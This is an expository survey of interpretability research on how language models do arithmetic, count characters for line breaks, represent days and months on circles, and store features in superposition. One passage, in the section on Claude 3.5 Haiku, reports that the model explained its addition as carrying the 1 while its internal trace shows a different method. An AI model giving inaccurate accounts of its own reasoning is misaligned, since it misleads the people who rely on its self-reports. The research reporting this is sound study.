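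With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average value, faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit, and equals 1 whenever the circuit answers correctly. An average of 0.96 therefore means that the circuit gets some prompts wrong, but not necessarily 4% of them. Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (hidden units) per layer are enough, or 1.5% of the total. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, about 45% of which are specific to that operation.

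Many of these neurons respond to a simple condition. One fires strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other conditions concern a remainder, a pattern of digits, or whether the two numbers are equal. Several conditions together can determine the answer, though no single one does. Suppose some neurons add 1 to the logits of 150 to 180, others add 1 to the logits of numbers that end in 8, and others add 1 to the logits of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. The logit of 158 then rises by 3, and no other logit rises by more than 2. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

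The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. To test for a match, they took the prompts that satisfy a rule and an equal number of prompts that activate the neuron most, and required the two sets to overlap by 60%. This threshold is easy to reach for broad rules. About half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron that fired at random would score about 50% on the rule "the first number is even". The researchers also tried many rules on each neuron, which made a chance match more likely.

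The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. For each prompt, they also switched off neurons chosen only from the rules that the prompt satisfies. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply. The labels therefore help predict which neurons matter for which sums.

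They are less useful for predicting errors. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They found that the neurons took on their final roles gradually, with no sign of a different mechanism earlier on. They saw no sudden change like the one grokking produces in small networks, but the earliest version they studied could already do some arithmetic.

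### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also had a component that rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation vector for a number a as

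h(a) = C·B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine numbers: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of fitted coefficients. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line, and nine coordinates stand in for the 4,096 numbers in GPT-J's residual stream.

They propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, which adds the angles on each circle, as small networks do in modular addition. The calculation for 36 + 59 is shown below, with angles measured in turns and whole turns dropped.

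| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The summed angles are exactly those of 95. The model doesn't need to carry, because the circle with period 100 represents two-digit numbers whole. As in modular addition, the other circles help tell neighbouring numbers apart.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran each model on a prompt with a different first number, then replaced the activations at that number's position with the helix's values for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for a. The table compares the effect in GPT-J with that of inserting the real activations for a, using the best layer in each case. The last column shows the effect of a strong baseline, which keeps the nine directions in which the activations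 vary most.

| Task | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of the information needed for the task, and more than the baseline does. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order. On the other three tasks, the baseline does better, which suggests that the activations contain useful information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

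Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the helix through the layers of GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLP layers convert it into logits. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron's input with a sum of linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. The fit uses 27 numbers per neuron, compared with the neuron's 4,096 input weights. The model performed about three quarters as well with the fitted inputs as with the real ones.

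Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons that read the helices for a and b and layers that output the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the decisive step, the computation that turns the first two helices into the third. The evidence for a helix of the sum is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama3-8B, which is the main source of evidence for the bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama3.1-8B uses modified or additional methods.

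The periodic structure helps to explain errors. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly, and a general downward slope favours the smaller one. A failure to carry explains the errors less well, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

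A straight line would be a simpler way to represent numbers, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums below 100, this method was correct less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third description comes from researchers who traced individual sums through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. They used attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the output. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that these contributions matter because one cannot tell from a list of active features alone which route the model took to its answer.

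To build such a graph, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from a small number of active features. The graph describes this substitute, which only approximates the real model, so they checked the graph's main connections by changing features in the real model.

For 36 + 59, the graph divides into two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination. This feature then activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

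When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are thus fairly separate, but the arithmetic inside them does not fully match the features' labels.

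The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses one component for adding last digits across contexts.

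When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is a correct method, but it isn't the one the model had used. The attribution graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. The model had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had learned to add through a separate process of weight changes.

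### When a rule is also a wave

The rough path and the last-digit path fit easily with the helix, because its circle with period 100 locates the sum approximately and its circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The helix is harder to reconcile with the bag of heuristics, which Nikankin and colleagues present as an alternative to any single algorithm.

A neuron that fires for a range of results can be a sample of a wave. If s is the result, the expression

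ReLU(cos(2π(s − 165)/100) − 0.59)

is positive for s from 151 to 179, which is almost exactly the range of the neuron in the example of 226 − 68. It is also positive from 51 to 79 and from 251 to 279. Adding a second wave with period 200, also centred on 165, and raising the threshold to 1.48 removes these repeats for all results from 0 to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that a period of 200 was common in the effects of GPT-J's neurons on the logits.

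A wave with period 2, the shortest period, has one value at even numbers and another at odd numbers, so "fires when the sum is odd" and "follows a wave with period 2" describe the same behavior.

The helix as fitted cannot produce some rules. Nikankin and colleagues show a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8. Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 each repeat their value at 0 when they reach 100, so they cannot distinguish the two numbers, even though only 0 is a multiple of 8. In Haiku, some features respond to sums that start with 9 or with 95, and a few smooth waves approximate these sharp boundaries poorly.

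The bag of heuristics also does not explain how a neuron can respond to a property of the result. A unit that adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and then applies a ReLU cannot fire only when the sum is 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it fires on the first two, it must also fire on at least one of the others, whose sums are 4 and 6. An earlier step therefore has to combine the numbers. In the clock algorithm this step multiplies waves, and in Haiku the features for pairs of last digits carry it out.

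Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to connecting the neurons with the waves. They found the directions at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that hold the result of an addition, and identified the 28 neurons in that layer that write most strongly to those directions. Switching off these neurons, 0.2% of the layer, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

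Each of the 28 neurons fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each also writes to the directions that represent a wave with the same period. The selection made it likely that each neuron would write to directions for some wave, but it did not guarantee that the periods would match. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow whose angle encodes the sum. For 18 + 4, the arrow for each period points to the position of 22 on that period's circle. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

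These neurons may also perform the missing multiplication. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the residual stream. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, the first quantity depends mainly on one of the numbers and the second on the other in about 17 of the 28 neurons. On ordinary sums, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers, so the multiplication is less clear there. GPT-J has no gates and must form its products in another way.

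The model uses the same neurons for questions such as which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Sometimes it output 114, as expected if the copied waves had no period longer than 100.

This makes it likely that much of the bag of heuristics is the helix described one neuron at a time, at least for addition in this model. But waves may not be the whole mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the waves to ten times their normal size to steer answers reliably by changing only the waves, and the 28 neurons belong to a single layer.

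To compare the two explanations directly, an experimenter could use some of the sums to fit two substitutes for each important neuron. One would be a rule that switches the neuron fully on or off, and the other a few waves with a threshold, both with the same number of adjustable quantities. The experimenter would then run the model on the remaining sums with each set of substitutes. If the neurons are separate memorised rules, the model should stay more accurate with the rule substitutes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits in GPT-J are half of this experiment, but none of these studies replaced the neurons with rules. A second test would be to set the waves to a value between two whole numbers, such as 14.5. Neurons that sample a wave should respond at an intermediate strength, while neurons that implement rules should mostly stay fully on or off.

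The result would affect how long the description must be. Thousands of unrelated rules are a long, discrete description. If a few waves generate the rules, the description is short and continuous, though so far it reproduces only part of the behaviour. Neither description guarantees how the model will behave. A guarantee would be most useful for sums that can appear anywhere in a longer text, because nobody can test the model on every possible text.

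### Other formats, longer numbers and newer models

The rules do not depend much on the problem's format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. A compact set of neurons was important in all three formats and usually matched the same types of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the later stages are compatible across formats, but it is weaker evidence about how the neurons compute, because activations from a successful run may already contain the answer.

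*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models of different kinds all represent numbers with waves. In models trained only on addition, however, the waves depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When each number was a single token, several strategies were possible, and the one a model learned varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates its weights.

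Longer numbers require more than a helix for each token. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split every number into single digits and must reassemble them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions and confirmed their roles by intervening on them. Carrying is harder when numbers are split this way, because a model that writes from left to right must choose the first digit of the answer before it has written the others. That first digit can depend on the last digits of the inputs, since 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999 but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000.

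Multiplication is less well understood. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.90 for multiplication, but only 6 to reach 0.97 for addition. The helix also worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 than for adding. None of these studies explains how a model multiplies two long numbers.

The error rates in this research do not describe current models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and its scores depend heavily on the test. It got 23% of additions right when Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and no instructions, and 80.5% when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told it to output only a number. Llama3-8B scored 97% on the first, harder test. A high score does not show whether today's strongest models still add with the same rules or waves.

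## Counting characters in a line: curved representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some tasks depend on quantities that don't appear in the text, unlike addition, where a prompt such as "36 + 59" contains both numbers. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and to predict where a line will end, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far. Its input is a list of token IDs, which don't directly indicate how long each token is.

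Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped ordinary prose at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. In their main example, the maximum is 50 characters and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, and Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits without a break.

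### From token lengths to a count

The embedding table already contains information about token length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 lay roughly on a circle, with a ripple in a third dimension.

Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a character count for the line. One head attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line. A token has about four characters on average, so attention to the break indicates a count of around 16. Further along the line, the head spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. If none of its attention reaches the break, the line must be at least about 12 tokens long, which indicates a count near 48. The head then adjusts its estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than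 average.

Other heads switch at different distances from the break, so their estimates complement one another. The summed outputs of five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and those of 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Haiku combines overlapping approximations, whereas a program would add the token lengths. Classifiers trained to read the count after these layers are typically off by five characters.

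### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve, which the researchers call a feature manifold. A straight-line fit to the activations also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a model stores a number along a line.

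A curve is useful because it helps a model tell neighbouring values apart in the limited space it has for each quantity. Suppose a model has to store 150 counts as vectors of length at most 1. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 0.042 |
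| Circle plus waves two and three times as fast | 6 | 0.090 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

The line needs the fewest dimensions, but it puts neighbouring counts so close together that a little noise would mix them up. Giving each count its own direction avoids this but takes 150 dimensions. The six-dimensional curve winds back and forth, which fits more length within the same bounds and gives it more than twice the circle's resolution.

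Because the curve winds, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts alternately falls and rises as the counts get further apart (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In the six-dimensional example, it is −0.44 for counts 31 apart, about 0.02 for counts 53 apart, and −0.33 for counts 75 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of pattern in Haiku and call it ringing. They also reproduced it in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their near neighbours and repel all the others.

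Waves like those in the example describe Haiku's curve fairly well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible set of the same number of directions. Unlike in the example, Haiku's resolution gets coarser as the count rises.

### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku also needs the width of the lines, so at each line break it uses a second curve to represent the length of the line that just ended. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. An attention head multiplies the activations at the current position by one matrix and those at an earlier position by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier position gets.

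On a single circle, the comparison works as follows. Let the current count i have the angle wi and the line width k the angle wk. If the head's matrices rotate the count forward by s characters, the dot product is

cos(w(i + s − k)),

which is largest when k − i = s, that is, when s characters remain. The head therefore attends most to the previous line break when the line is about to end, whatever the width. This formula has the same form as the logits in modular addition. On a straight line the trick is impossible, because the dot product would be proportional to i times k, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak where they nearly match.

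In Haiku, the vectors for character count and line width are poorly aligned before a boundary head acts on them, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after the head's matrices transform the vectors, the maximum similarity is nearly 1 and occurs at widths slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

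A single boundary head does not distinguish every number of remaining characters. For example, the output of the first head examined is similar for 5 and 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs vary most over other ranges, so the sum of the three outputs separates all the values. This sum lies close to a curve in two dimensions.

### A linear decision

Near the end of the model, Haiku combines the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. The two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so the sum of their vectors preserves both numbers, and a flat boundary can separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. If they shared a direction, the sum might be the same for nine characters left and three needed as for three left and nine needed.

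Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations in three dimensions and applied it to real text. Its AUC was 0.91, so a randomly chosen place with a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time. Some errors arose because Haiku predicted a different word from the one that followed.

The researchers did not work out how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it accounts for uncertainty in its count, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Their account compactly describes the main pathway from token lengths to a line break, but it would not reproduce Haiku's probabilities.

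### Changing the count

The interventions support the main steps. Removing the count's main directions from one early layer raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether Haiku predicted a break, and changing only the count's six dimensions was enough. Changing the two dimensions that represent the space left on the line also controlled the prediction. These substitutions are good evidence that the subspaces carry the quantities, although the most detailed tests used a single prompt.

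Another test used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings tried in the same place, most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction. The most disruptive strings were mainly code symbols and delimiters, and they tended to draw the most attention away from the line break.

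This is stronger evidence than a good fit on ordinary prose, since nobody would have thought of "@@" without knowing about the heads. It also shows that the account is far from supporting a guarantee about line breaks in arbitrary text. A proof would have to bound the effect of every string that can attract these heads, and Gurnee and colleagues found their examples by searching.

### Ten features or one curve

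Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same activity using sparse features. In a dictionary of 10 million, they found ten that respond to the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

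Describing the representation alone takes about as much space either way, since one description lists ten directions and the other gives a curve in six dimensions. The feature description becomes longer than the geometric one when they also have to cover what the heads do. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, describing a boundary head takes a table of 100 interactions, while the geometric description needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a complexity tax. The feature description also leaves out the fact that all 100 numbers in the table follow from one offset.

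The curve also leaves out information, because it shows only averages for each count. Three of the features the researchers found respond to roughly the same range of counts, but one responds more strongly when lines are long and another when the position is near the end of the line. Drawing the curve also requires knowing which quantity to average over. The researchers first looked for the mechanism with probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they had not separated the count from the line width. They learned what to look for from the features. The choice of the next word involves no obvious quantity, so they had only the features to work with there.

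Neither description is strictly discrete. The features form a finite list, but the count depends on each feature's activation strength, which is a real number. Rounding every feature to on or off would leave only a rough range of counts, and a line break can depend on a single character.

In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found less orderly features in Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish capture, in which a few features span the whole curve and are active together, from tiling, in which each feature covers one stretch. Across five types of sparse autoencoder, the features for concepts such as years and colours fell between the two. Many overlapping features shared each curve, and reconstructing a curve took far more features than the curve has dimensions.

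Bhalla and colleagues partly reassembled the curves by grouping features that tend to switch on together or exclude each other. This recovered known manifolds for temperature and colour, as well as one they had not known about for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions failed. They consider even the first method unreliable because some features respond to several unrelated things.

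### Open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in several families of models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents with lines of 150 characters. Accuracy at the line breaks was 12% to 20% for the GPT-2 models, 64% for Pythia-410m and 78% for Gemma-2-9B. Size is not the main factor, since the largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the training data.

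Most of the stronger models also had a smooth, ordered curve for the count, but a linear probe worked best at layers 3 to 18, rather than in the first two layers as in Haiku. The curve also took up fewer dimensions than Haiku's, with three usually containing over 94% of the variance. T-Tech's setup may partly explain these differences. It used a single line width, so the count and the remaining space always add up to 150, and a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. The curve in the later layers could therefore represent the remaining space, which Haiku also computes later than the count and in fewer dimensions. Intervening on the models might have shown which of the two the curve represents, but T-Tech did not do this.

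Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used line widths from 30 to 80 and still found that the curve appeared late in Gemma 3 4B. It formed a clear spiral only at layers 18 to 22 of 34, although the directions representing the count affected the output more strongly in the first few layers. At layer 20, seven of the eight clearest position features each closely matched the response of a single neuron, so a researcher could describe part of that model's curve with individual neurons, without a learned dictionary.

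### Other ordered quantities

Curves like Haiku's do not appear for every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined four tasks in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation depth of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They averaged the activations for each value, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance.

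| Quantity | Probe score on unseen tokens | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98% to 99.6% correct | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 53% to 57% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94% to 95% correct | 2 to 3 |
| Table row | 75% to 82% correct | 1 to 4 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 | 4 to 5 |

The averages for order of magnitude followed no clear sequence. None of the top sparse features for it in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily with the size of the number, though a probe could partly recover the order of magnitude. Bassi and Tomar suggest that curves are clean when a token's identity largely determines the quantity, and messier when the model has to combine information from several positions or extract meaning. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this explanation well, since it depends on every token in the line and still forms a clean curve.

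The number of directions is also a poor measure of how clean a representation is. Haiku's curve is orderly, but it needs six directions to capture 95% of its variance because it winds. The bracket result is less clean than its single dimension suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, depth zero has its own direction while depths 2 to 10 are almost indistinguishable, so the single dimension may mainly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". The bracket probe also scored at least 99% on its training data, far above its score on new tokens.

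Replacing the three main directions for each quantity sharply reduced the probes' accuracy, but replacing random directions usually did not. This shows where the information is, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the models' predictions depend on it.

### Circles for days and months

The best-known curved representations are circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse features with similar directions. By their definition, a feature needs several dimensions if it is not reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible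 because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. When the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle may only identify the starting month, since Feucht and colleagues found that the model does the addition in base 10.

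Researchers disagree about whether the points between the days on the circle have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that the circle does not represent continuous time. The largest shift for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

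Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days gave points closer to the centre, but still in line with one of the days rather than between them. On this evidence, the circle is better described as seven discrete states that happen to lie in a ring.

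They acknowledge that the model's seven words for the days account for much of the step-like pattern, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete. Character counts may behave differently, because Haiku's features for neighbouring counts overlap and its typical error of five characters rules out 150 separate states. Moving gradually along Haiku's curve and checking for steps would test this directly.

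### Where the curves come from

A circle may also reflect the text a model learned from more than any calculation the model performs. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that the frequency with which two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle for months and a smooth curve for years in word-embedding models, and the predicted shapes also matched those in large language models. The geometry remained when they removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that also affects many other words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetry groups, where the embeddings are built from the same irreducible representations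 that appear in networks trained to multiply permutations.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that shape and meaning are linked in general, with the cosine similarity of two activations encoding the shortest path between them along the manifold. If these theories are right, we should expect curves for many quantities that a model never computes with. The rotation by the boundary heads and the effect of changing the count are therefore better evidence of a mechanism for Haiku's character count than the shape of the curve.

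## More features than neurons, and networks trained with sparse weights

Haiku's curve fits 150 character counts into six dimensions because the directions for different counts overlap. Networks can also represent unrelated features with overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it is a major reason researchers struggle to read an algorithm off a language model's weights.

### Three features in two dimensions

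Suppose a network has to store three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, in two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and store the sum h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so the reading for x₁ is

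ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃).

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is active, too low when two are, and useless when all three are. The scheme therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely active.

Researchers had speculated about superposition before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were often active together, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored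 all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, this never happens. If Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the loss of such a linear network behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows with any overlap between two different features. In a linear network, the penalty for overlap always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature. A ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so negative overlaps add no error when only one feature is active.

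Positive overlaps are harder to avoid as the number of features grows. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour unless the network subtracts a bias. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size. If k features are active, each reading is typically off by about √(k/d), even for inactive features. With 10 active features and 1,000 dimensions, the typical error is 0.1. A proof that used only the size of the overlaps would have to treat this as structureless error and allow for all the overlaps having the same sign, which gives an error of about 0.3.

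Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks, though they thought it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

### Logic without a neuron for each gate

In these toy networks, superposition mainly serves to store features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that a network can also compute with more features than it has neurons. Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no inputs. The obvious network has one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons.

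In their construction, each neuron instead sums a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds whenever at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each neuron receives each input with probability 0.1, and only inputs A and B are active. About 100 neurons receive both A and B, and all of them output 1, so their average output, which estimates the AND of A and B, is 1. About 100 neurons receive both A and some inactive input C. Roughly a tenth of these also receive B and output 1, so the estimate for A and C is about 0.1 instead of 0. For a pair of inactive inputs, the estimate is about 0.01. A threshold of one half would almost certainly separate A and B from every other pair.

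The function can be described in one line of logic, but no neuron represents any single AND. Each neuron reads about 100 inputs and so responds to nearly 5,000 pairs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' construction uses about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With added layers that clean up the errors, it can also compute deep circuits of m gates per layer with about m^(2/3) neurons per layer, provided that few features are active at any stage.

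Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide layer with random weights contains every pairwise AND in readable form. A probe can therefore find a feature in a network that was never trained to compute or use it. For this reason, they advise caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders play a part in the computation.

### How many neurons a circuit needs

A network usually needs a particular set of ANDs rather than all of them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved how far superposition can shrink such a network. Their lower bound on its size comes from counting the possible sets of ANDs. There are about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose an ordered list of 1,000 pairs from 1,000 inputs. An architecture that can compute any of these lists needs a different setting of its weights for each, so the weights must hold about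 18,900 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is nearly 2,400 weights, or one 49 × 49 matrix.

In general, computing m′ chosen ANDs takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits of weights. A network made of a few square matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, therefore needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound still holds, with different constants, if the network may be wrong on some inputs. This doesn't contradict the construction for all pairs, because computing all pairs is a single fixed function, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs were chosen.

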